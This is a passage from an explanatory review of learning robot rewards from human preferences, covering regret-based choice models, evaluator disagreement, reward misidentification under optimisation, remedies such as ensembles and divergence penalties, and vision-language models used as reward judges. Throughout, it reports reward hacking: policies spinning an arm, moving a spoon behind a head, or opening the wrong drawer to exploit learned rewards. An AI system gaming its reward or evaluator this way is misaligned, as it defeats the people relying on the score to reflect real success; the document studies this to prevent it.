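$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

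where V* is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given state. A robot that makes the best possible choices throughout the clip has a regret of 0, even if it starts in a bad position.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per metre. In one clip, it sprints and ends up toppling, with no way to avoid a fall. In the other, it starts off balance, catches itself and moves on slowly. With invented values, the calculation is:

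| Clip | Best available at start | Reward in clip | Best available at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint into a fall | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 − (3 + 0) = 2 |
| Recovery | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 − (1 + 3) = 0 |

The sprint collects 2 more points, so the summed-reward formula predicts that an evaluator will choose it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. The regret formula instead gives a probability of 0.88 to the recovery, which has 2 points less regret. Knox and colleagues use a similar example, in which one car speeds towards a wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. They expect most readers to prefer the escape.

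To test the idea, researchers collected 1,812 choices from 50 people between clips of a delivery van moving on a grid. Each move cost money, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50 dollars. The participants learned these values first, so the researchers could calculate both the summed reward and the regret of every clip.

The regret formula predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that people's actual answers were given a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Neither formula was very accurate, although answers of "no preference" limited how low the loss could go. When the researchers held the difference in collected reward constant, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

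The regret formula also led to better policies when there was little data. With more data, both led to nearly optimal behaviour, but the summed-reward formula needed extra comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to help it. Without them, it produced a policy worse than moving at random.

Using the wrong formula doesn't always lead to the wrong policy. Suppose people choose by regret, and a reward model trained with the summed-reward formula learns the negative of each step's regret exactly. The best available steps then score 0 and all others score less, so maximising the total still selects the best steps. With a few hundred answers, though, the reward model won't be exact. It may also add a constant to every step, which can change which policy gets the highest total when episodes vary in length.

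Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret formula assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they lack expertise. It is much harder to see whether a hopper could have jumped better from the same position than to see that a van has doubled back, so the result may not carry over fully to robot movement.

### Training people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how people answer instead of changing the formula. They used similar grid worlds and compared each group with people who received no such guidance. The table shows whether each change moved people's answers significantly closer to the intended formula:

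| Change | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's summed reward or regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Teach them, then switch to a new task | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | Yes, slightly | No |

The groups in the first experiment had about 40 people each, but those in the other experiments had only 9 or 10, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed there.

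The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new task tired people out. There was also less room for improvement. In the new task, the regret formula fitted untrained people's answers better than the summed-reward formula fitted the answers of people trained to use it. This supports the claim that people naturally judge decisions.

A closer fit between people's answers and the formula didn't always produce a better reward. In the original task, people trained to use summed reward gave answers that matched the formula, but the rewards learned from them performed comparatively poorly.

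The reworded question asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage people to use summed reward. The 2017 instruction to judge only events in the clip is similar, so it may have pushed the contractors towards the formula the algorithm assumed. The effects of wording can be hard to predict, though. In a version of the grid world with random outcomes, a question meant to encourage a third formula significantly moved answers towards regret instead.

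In all these experiments, the participants knew what each event was worth. When the goal is a graceful walk, nobody can show people the correct total for a clip or teach them to calculate it. A designer can still choose carefully what question to ask people about the clips, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave tests on robots to future work.

### What happens when evaluators disagree

The standard method combines everyone's answers into one reward. Suppose 60% of evaluators always prefer a lively gait and 40% always prefer a calm one. A reward model trained on their answers will predict that the lively gait wins with probability 0.6, which requires the lively gait's total reward to be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher than the calm gait's. The reward would be the same if every evaluator were nearly indifferent and chose the lively gait 60% of the time.

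In both cases, a policy that maximises this reward will always use the lively gait. This does little harm if everyone is nearly indifferent, but if tastes differ, 40% of people get the gait they like less every time. The program can't distinguish the two cases unless it records who gave each answer.

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address disagreement in a set of crowdsourced comparisons of simulated robots. Annotators may contradict each other, and the same annotator may judge the same pair differently at different times. The researchers trained a reward model with four parts, called experts, and a network that sets how much weight each expert gets for a given clip. This method had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, though it wasn't best on every task.

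The weights depend on the clip and not on the evaluator, so each clip gets the same score whether the evaluator prefers lively gaits or calm ones. The method can apply different criteria to different kinds of behaviour, but it can't train a robot to suit each person's taste. Methods that filter out unreliable answers may similarly discard a minority's consistent preferences as errors.

PREC, the method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, keeps track of who gave each answer. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's answers. It then retrains each reward model mainly on its own group's answers, with a small weight on everyone else's so that a model with a small group doesn't overfit. PREC repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

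A few answers can be enough to tell which group a user belongs to. Suppose there are two equally likely groups, each with its own reward model. If one model gives each of the user's answers a probability of 0.7 and the other gives each a probability of 0.5, then after ten answers the odds in favour of the first group are (0.7/0.5)¹⁰, or about 29 to 1.

Each user gives too few answers to reliably train a separate reward for their own tastes. Every extra policy also needs testing before release, a serious burden for devices such as medical exoskeletons. In tests with simulated users, PREC beat both a single shared policy and individual policies on three measures of overall user welfare. The designer chooses the number of groups, so someone with unusual tastes may still end up in a group that fits badly.

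*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) takes another approach, which is to describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares:

$$r_{\text{person}} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots$$

The program learns the features f from many people's answers, so for a new person it only has to learn the weights w. Someone who likes lively movement might have a positive weight on a feature that has a negative weight for someone else. The benefit of learning separate weights for each person grew with the number of evaluators and with how much they differed. Where nearly everyone agrees, as with obvious faults in human motion, one shared reward may work almost as well.

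### Letting evaluators say more

An evaluator who has to choose between two clips they don't understand can only guess. The "can't tell" option keeps these guesses out of the training data, but the reward model then gets no direct training on behaviour that people find hard to judge, and it still has to score that behaviour when the policy produces it. Frequent "can't tell" answers may mean that evaluators need a different camera angle or a longer clip.

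Evaluators can also explain their choices. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) asked people to compare videos of two robot policies, with the option of a tie, and to explain their answer in writing. Requiring a reason made the answers more accurate. The project used these comparisons to evaluate policies, but written reasons could also help designers find errors in training data. If an evaluator prefers a clip of the hovering hand "because it picked up the ball", the designer learns that the evaluator wants a grasp and that the video is misleading.

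## Why do learned rewards fail when a policy optimises them?

A reward model can predict an evaluator's choices almost perfectly and still train a bad policy. It learns from clips of certain kinds of behaviour, so its scores for very different behaviour are little better than guesses. The policy moves towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be something that no clip showed. This problem, called distribution shift, can produce a bad policy even if every answer from the evaluator was correct.

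### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a robot could adopt any of 1,000 gaits that don't appear in any clip. All of them are worthless, with a true value of 0, and the reward model's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 3.2. If a good gait from the clips has a true value of 2 and the model scores it correctly, a policy that maximises the score will choose a worthless gait over the good one.

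Picking the highest score therefore favours overestimates, and a wider search finds larger ones. With only 10 strange gaits, their highest score would typically be about 1.5, and the good gait would usually score higher. Real errors are less random than in this example, and a policy changes its behaviour gradually instead of comparing a list of gaits. But policies trained to imitate recorded motion exploited frozen discriminators in much the same way. *CriticHack* (2026) studies the problem in reward models that judge robots from images.

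### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested whether plenty of good data prevents the problem. It used three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to produce 324 recordings of varying quality. A program compared every possible pair using the true reward, producing 52,326 labelled comparisons. A person taking five seconds per comparison would need about 73 hours. The researchers also gave the reward model all the inputs needed to calculate the true reward.

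They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged three runs:

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These failures occur even when the policy optimises the learned reward well. On Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast, because that behaviour earned the highest learned reward. It scored 45 under that reward, while the policy that reached the target scored 3.

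The recordings included folded arms, which the model correctly scored below successful reaches, but no spinning this fast. High joint speeds were slightly more common in the good recordings, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. If that weight were 0.1, for example, a joint speed of 2 would add only 0.2 to the reward and hardly affect the test accuracy, but a speed of 50 would add 5, which could outweigh everything else.

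On the feeding task, success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. On Reacher and itch scratching, success never exceeded 10%.

HalfCheetah was an exception. Its true reward depends mainly on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs. With the full set of comparisons, the learned reward correctly scored the expert above the new policy, so the new policy's poor results came from the training algorithm. Simple rewards based on a directly measured quantity may therefore be much safer to learn than the other results suggest.

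### The spoon behind the head

The feeding task shows how a reward model can fit nearly all its data and still have learned the wrong rule. The robot should bring the spoon close to the mouth, so the reward should fall with the absolute distance between them. The model instead learned something close to the signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it:

| Spoon position | Reward from absolute distance | Reward from signed distance |
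|---|---|---|
| 3 in front | −3 | −3 |
| 2 in front | −2 | −2 |
| 1 in front | −1 | −1 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 5 behind | −5 | +5 |

The two rules give identical rewards in the first four rows. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts the same choices under both, and no number of comparisons between these positions can show which rule is right. The rules differ only when the spoon is behind the head. For a comparison between single moments, the signed rule predicts a 0.993 probability that an evaluator would prefer the spoon 5 units behind the mouth to the spoon at the mouth.

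In most of the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed rule made few mistakes on the test data. A policy that maximises that rule moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Thousands more recordings from the front wouldn't fix this, but a few clips of the spoon behind the head might.

### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and hidden variables

Tien and colleagues also studied what makes such errors more likely. On Reacher, joint angles and joint speeds don't affect the true reward. Removing them from the reward model's inputs greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more were added back. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because the reward model had misused a relevant one, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. For a graceful walk, a designer may not know which inputs are irrelevant, and joint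 speeds probably matter.

A simulated evaluator that chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, yet the resulting policies did far worse than those trained on perfect labels. Higher test accuracy did not guarantee a better policy. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

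Variables hidden from the reward model caused a different failure. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time. When the reward model had that information, the robot succeeded 97% of the time in this experiment. The policy itself didn't need the information, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it. A reward model may therefore need inputs that the robot's controller can do without, such as contact forces from the simulator.

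Some relevant facts are also hard to compute from the inputs. A successful scratch requires touching the right area, moving along it and not pressing too hard. The reward model had all the necessary measurements but didn't learn to combine them, even with more data, a larger network and perfect labels. Adding one input that recorded whether the robot had made a proper scratch greatly improved performance, but programming that input means writing most of the reward by hand.

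### Why low error doesn't guarantee a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with a low average error on its data can still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret here is the difference in return between the best policy and the learned one, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies.

The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. The reward model's error is the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the data, divided by the range of the true reward. If the state-action pairs that a bad policy uses make up less than a fraction ε of the data, then some learned reward has an error below ε and makes that policy optimal.

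The proof constructs this reward:

$$\hat R(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{the highest value of } R & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is in } B \\ R(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The error is zero outside B and at most the full range of the reward inside it. Because B makes up less than ε of the data, the average error stays below ε. The bad policy now receives the highest possible reward at every step, so no policy can beat it. For example, if fast spinning makes up 0.5% of the data, a reward model can give it the same reward as perfect reaching and still have an average error of no more than 0.5% of the reward range.

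If the data include every possible state-action pair with positive probability, a low enough error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. The rarer the least likely pair is, the lower the error must be. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a robot whose joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values.

The theorem shows that a harmful reward can fit the data, not that training will produce one. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) describe a wrong reward that did little harm. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square, which it then hid from view by standing on it. The reward model learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible, which the researchers confirmed by giving it an image with the goal removed. Policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even after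 the researchers added a second goal. But if the grid had contained an object that deleted the goals, an agent trained on the learned reward would have gone straight to it.

### Harder search with human labels

The strongest recent evidence about robots and human labels comes from planning. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) started with a policy that copied recorded behaviour. At each step, their planner made 256 random variations of the policy's plan for the next 20 steps and scored them with the reward model. It then averaged the plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carried out the first action of the averaged plan. A harder search gave the top-scoring plans more of the weight.

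The table gives the average true return. The walking tasks used 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons each:

| Task and labels | Copied policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowdsourced | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowdsourced | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
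| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

In every row, hard search on a learned reward did worse than no search. On Hopper, though, much of the loss came from planning only 20 steps ahead, which can miss a later fall even when the reward is correct.

With human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the reward model predicted held-out choices with 97% accuracy. The arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it. The problem seems to have been the 55 pairs the evaluator couldn't tell apart. When the researchers replaced all 300 answers with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used the true order only for the pairs the evaluator had decided, it never opened the drawer. A planner has to choose between very similar plans, and the evaluator's clear decisions provide little information about how to rank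 them.

In the B-Pref benchmark, by contrast, an evaluator that called ties or skipped questions was more useful for a four-legged robot than one that always chose. Ties may harm the learning of fine manipulation but not of a gait, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

Accuracy on held-out clips poorly predicted how well a reward model would rank the planner's options. One drawer model was 88% accurate, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the plans being compared. It is more informative to test a reward model on the behaviours the optimiser is choosing between.

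Harder search can also help, and on a window-opening task it improved results with every number of labels tested. These results don't show how much performance a trained policy would lose, because a planner searches afresh at each step, whereas a policy learns over millions of steps.

### Asking about the new behaviour

The most direct remedy is to keep showing the evaluator clips of the policy's latest behaviour. An evaluator who sees a spoon go behind a person's head will reject the clip, and training on that judgement can correct the reward model's error.

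In 2017, when Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the Atari game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player often misses the ball and seldom scores, so the early clips probably taught the reward model more about losing points than about winning them.

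Bakshi and Bose found a similar benefit from new questions on the drawer task. They collected 250 comparisons of recorded behaviour and 250 of their planner's behaviour. With this mix, the average return under hard search was 834, compared with 504 when all 500 comparisons came from the recordings.

Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always solve the problem. Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test with 50 rounds of updates. In each round, they recorded 10 episodes of the latest policy, and a program compared them with each other and with the older recordings. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

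Choosing which behaviours to compare can help prevent these failures. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward and learn only a correction to it. They compare the policy that maximises the current reward with a reference policy that needn't be very good. If the evaluator rejects the optimised behaviour, training favours lowering that behaviour's reward over raising the alternative's. On the flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues had designed for tasks such as road traffic, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a program supplied the preferences, and the method has not yet been tested on a legged robot.

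More varied data before training can also expose a false rule. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built grid tasks in which an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The water is calm when the agent stops at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. Their method chooses recordings that should reduce the model's uncertainty and sorts them into a full ranking. On a task with lava, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. The statistical evidence was modest, with five runs per method. Two other ways of choosing questions were often no better than the standard method.

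*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model on existing preference labels, giving more weight to examples that resemble the policy's current behaviour. This improved language models, but it can't add information about behaviour missing from those examples.

### Training a new policy as a test

A policy that learned alongside its reward model may behave well even if the model is badly wrong in situations the policy doesn't encounter. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward model and using it to train a new policy from scratch.

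One experiment on HalfCheetah varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the original policy, but new policies trained on the frozen reward did worse on average, across ten reward models with five new policies each.

The comparisons may explain this. With 8 million steps, the original policy quickly became good, so most clips showed fast running, whereas with 1 million they ranged from poor to good. A new policy begins by flailing, and a reward model trained mostly on comparisons between good runs and slightly better ones may give it little useful guidance. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they didn't find the same pattern in small grid worlds.

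Retraining is a practical way to test a learned reward for simulated robots, because the simulator can run a new policy without further human answers. McKinney and colleagues had a true reward to judge the new policy, but people would have to watch it to judge whether a walk is graceful. A designer can ignore a failed test if they need only the original policy, but not if they want to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different robot.

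### Averaging several reward models

McKinney and colleagues found that an ensemble prevented these failures in one of their grid worlds. The grid had two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the reward models had little data about the outer room. A single network could mistakenly give a square in the outer room a very high score, and a new policy would then go to it. Some new policies earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged the scores from five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

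An example with invented scores shows how averaging helps. Suppose the inner room is worth 1 per step, and five networks score an unvisited square at 1.6, −0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.9. A policy trained on the first network alone would go to that square. The average score is 0.2, so a policy trained on the average would stay in the inner room.

This works only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. If each network's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of K networks has an error of

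$$\sigma_{\text{average}} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

If each network's error has standard deviation σ, averaging five networks reduces it to 0.45σ when their errors are independent, but only to 0.92σ when the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8. In the feeding task, networks trained on the same recordings might all make the same error of learning the signed distance.

Bakshi and Bose penalised plans that their five reward models disagreed about by subtracting one standard deviation of the models' scores from the average. With 500 synthetic labels, this raised the drawer return under hard search from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. With human labels, it opened in only 1 of 10 runs. The models' disagreement understated their error by a factor of up to 2.8 because they had learned from the same labels.

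*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards when networks or annotators disagree. It reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but its three annotators were simulated and gave reward scores, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on rewards learned from human comparisons.

*REBEL* (Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues, 2023) penalises overestimates more directly. When fitting the reward model, it subtracts from the objective a term proportional to the total reward the model gives the policy trained on it. The model can then give that policy a high total reward only if the comparisons support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. In simulated walking tasks, this method needed less data than PEBBLE to perform well.

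### Keeping the policy close to known behaviour

Another remedy lets the policy improve only within the range where the reward model has proved reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues base their penalty for this on the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's behaviour and a trusted policy's:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_{\text{new}}(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)} - 1$$

where μ is the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted. If the policies behave identically, χ² is 0. If the new policy does something that the trusted one never does, χ² is infinite.

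Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that is still consistent with a given correlation r between the learned and true rewards. They prove that the true improvement over the trusted policy is at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

where g is the improvement in the learned reward. The formula measures both rewards in standard deviations under the trusted policy's behaviour. Suppose r = 0.9 and g = 1. If χ² is 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.9 − 0.44 × 1 = 0.46. If χ² is 10, it is 0.9 − 0.44 × 3 = −0.41, so the policy may have become worse. In five environments, Liu and colleagues achieved better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. A designer who uses the guarantee still has to estimate r, and the true reward is unknown.

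A policy can also exploit a penalty meant to keep it close to the reward model's training data. Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator to recognise behaviour unlike that data, froze it, and penalised the policy for such behaviour. None of the penalty strengths they tried helped, and the policy did even worse, apparently because it exploited errors in the discriminator as well as in the reward model.

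Bakshi and Bose instead set the strength of the search by testing the reward model on pairs of the planner's own plans. An evaluator ranks 100 pairs, and the less the reward model's rankings match the evaluator's, the weaker the search. If they match no better than chance, the planner doesn't search at all. With rankings based on the true reward, this method succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. It kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return, so it avoided the severe failure but didn't improve on that policy.

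The choice of evaluator also matters, because people can't reveal a bias that the reward model learned from their own labels. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the person who had labelled the training data ranked the plans, but in all 10 when a second person ranked them.

Keeping the policy close to known behaviour suits a designer who wants to refine a decent walk, but not one who wants a backflip, because a policy that can't yet flip has to leave its known behaviour to learn. For a new movement, collecting new comparisons of the robot's current behaviour is the better-supported safeguard.

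## Can a vision-language model replace the human evaluator?

A vision-language model takes images or video and text as input, so a program can use it to rate how well a robot is following an instruction. Models trained on robot video now judge task success well enough to train real robot arms, although policies still learn behaviour that these models overrate. There is much less evidence that they can judge how well a robot moves.

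The main reason to use a vision-language model is speed. A person needs several seconds for each comparison and has to be available throughout training. On real robots, people often label every episode by hand, which *RoboReward* identifies as a major limit on the use of reinforcement learning. A model can score clips for as long as training runs, and the designer only has to describe the goal in a sentence.

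### Matching an image to a sentence

The simplest method uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on images with captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training makes the vectors of matching images and captions point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r = \frac{\text{text} \cdot \text{image}}{\lVert\text{text}\rVert\,\lVert\text{image}\rVert}$$

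If the text vector is (1, 0) and the image vector is (0.6, 0.8), the reward is 0.6. An image with the vector (0.8, 0.6) matches the text better, so the reward is 0.8. Real vectors have many more components, but the calculation is the same.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) used this reward to train a MuJoCo humanoid on eight poses from descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid succeeded in every episode for five of them: kneeling, standing, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in a lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged all the episodes, counting each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

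The researchers suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid, because its feet are round.

The reward was sensitive to how the simulation looked. With the standard colours, the humanoid knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Model size mattered even more. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models, and its success rate with the other three was 0%.

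Rocamonde and colleagues also tried adding a baseline description, such as "a humanoid robot", to make the reward less sensitive to irrelevant parts of the image. With vectors of length 1, the reward becomes

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \alpha\, s_L + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \rVert^2$$

where g is the goal's vector, s is the image's vector, and s_L is the nearest point to s on the line through the baseline and the goal. With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine. A larger α gives more weight to the difference between a robot and a kneeling robot. For kneeling, this brought the reward closer to human labels of individual images, though the robot learned the pose without it.

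This method suits poses better than gaits because it scores one image at a time. Similarity scores also tend to be noisy and depend heavily on the wording of the task, according to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025).

### Asking a model to compare images

A general-purpose model can answer the same kind of question as a human evaluator. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini-Pro or GPT-4V two images from the robot's experience and a description of the goal. The model first described how well each image met the goal. They then prompted it again to choose the better image or report no clear difference. They discarded the unclear pairs and trained a reward model on the rest with the Bradley-Terry formula, as they would with human answers.

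Wang and colleagues tested this method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling it. The method outperformed CLIP similarity on every task, and it also did better than asking the same model to score each image from 0 to 1. On six tasks, it matched or beat training on comparisons labeled using the known reward.

The model gave more correct answers than wrong ones on every task, and it was generally more accurate when the two images showed very different amounts of progress. But asking for comparisons may not be the best approach. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that asking for ratings of individual behaviours makes better use of the model.

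For the three tasks with a rigid robot arm, Wang and colleagues made the arm transparent in the images to focus the model on the object. This makes sense for checking whether a drawer is open, but it hides how the arm moved.

### Reward models trained on robot video

General-purpose models haven't had much practice at grading robots. Training them to do so requires examples of failure, and most large collections of robot video show successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* creates failures from successes in two ways:

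- It keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.
- It keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so that the robot has done only part of the task.

Together with real failures from another collection, this produced 45,072 training examples, scored from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). The researchers used them to train two versions of an existing vision-language model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared 22 models on 2,831 examples that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, had 0.91. Leaving the artificial failures out of training raised the smaller RoboReward model's error from 0.85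 to 1.45.

The researchers also trained a real robot arm with different rewards and measured its success over 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The trained model therefore provided much of the benefit of human rewards, though a human evaluator still did better on both tasks. There were few trials, and the gap on the drawer task was only two successes.

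In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people. For a successful demonstration, the target score rises steadily with time, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. This doesn't work for failures, because a robot may make progress and then drop the object. The model therefore also learns to predict which of two recordings better follows the instruction. Nobody has to score each frame of a failed attempt to rank it below a successful one.

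Liang and colleagues tested whether the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The model scored 0.31 when trained on progress alone, 0.54 when comparisons were added, and 0.64 when failed recordings were also included. The best RoboReward model scored 0.50.

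On a real arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. Training with RoboReward reached only 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object.

### Unsolved attempts that look like progress

Both of those real-robot experiments began with policies that sometimes succeeded. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *SOLE-R1*, where the robot began with random actions and its only reward was the model's estimate of its progress. Their own model, SOLE-R1, describes what has changed since the previous moment before it estimates progress. Its training data included 1.2 million such descriptions from about 41,000 videos, many of them altered to show mistakes or lost progress.

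Across 40 tasks, most of them simulated, robots trained with SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24. Robots trained with GPT-5 did so on 7 tasks, and those trained with Gemini 3 Pro on 5. Robometer and RoboReward had almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks. This is consistent with their earlier results, because improving a policy that already works some of the time is much easier than starting from random movement.

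Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress each model reported with the highest true reward the robot achieved. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through reward hacking, in which the robot found behaviour that the models rated as progress but that didn't solve the task. SOLE-R1 more often correctly classified the task as unsolved, but its rewards were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

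All the models could miss brief events or misjudge partly hidden objects. They also gave credit when a robot only appeared to make progress, such as when its gripper was close to an object it hadn't grasped. Training a version of SOLE-R1 on expert recordings with only simple reversals added substantially increased reward hacking. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were leading models in late 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a general ability to describe images was not enough.

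### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack*, published in October 2026, shows that a robot can learn to act on the wrong object even when its reward model separates successes from failures and its success rate rises during training. A designer might take these two results as reasons to trust the reward model.

In its first task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes. In 14.1%, it failed to open the middle drawer and pulled the upper one further out. The researchers trained this policy with different rewards and tested the results from the same 512 starting situations. The changes are in percentage points:

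| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last increase is well within the margin of error, so training on true completion raised success without a detectable rise in wrong-drawer failures. Since the task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, the extra wrong-drawer failures came from the learned rewards.

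The policies behaved similarly on a real arm without further training. In 120 trials of each kind of policy, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained with Robometer 24.2%, and those trained on true completion 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The real-arm results are less precise, but the difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards was still statistically significant.

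An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Robometer gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was only 54%, little better than guessing. These made up just 17% of the initial failures. Against the other 83%, in which the robot usually made little progress, the figure was 91%. The overall result is the weighted average:

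$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

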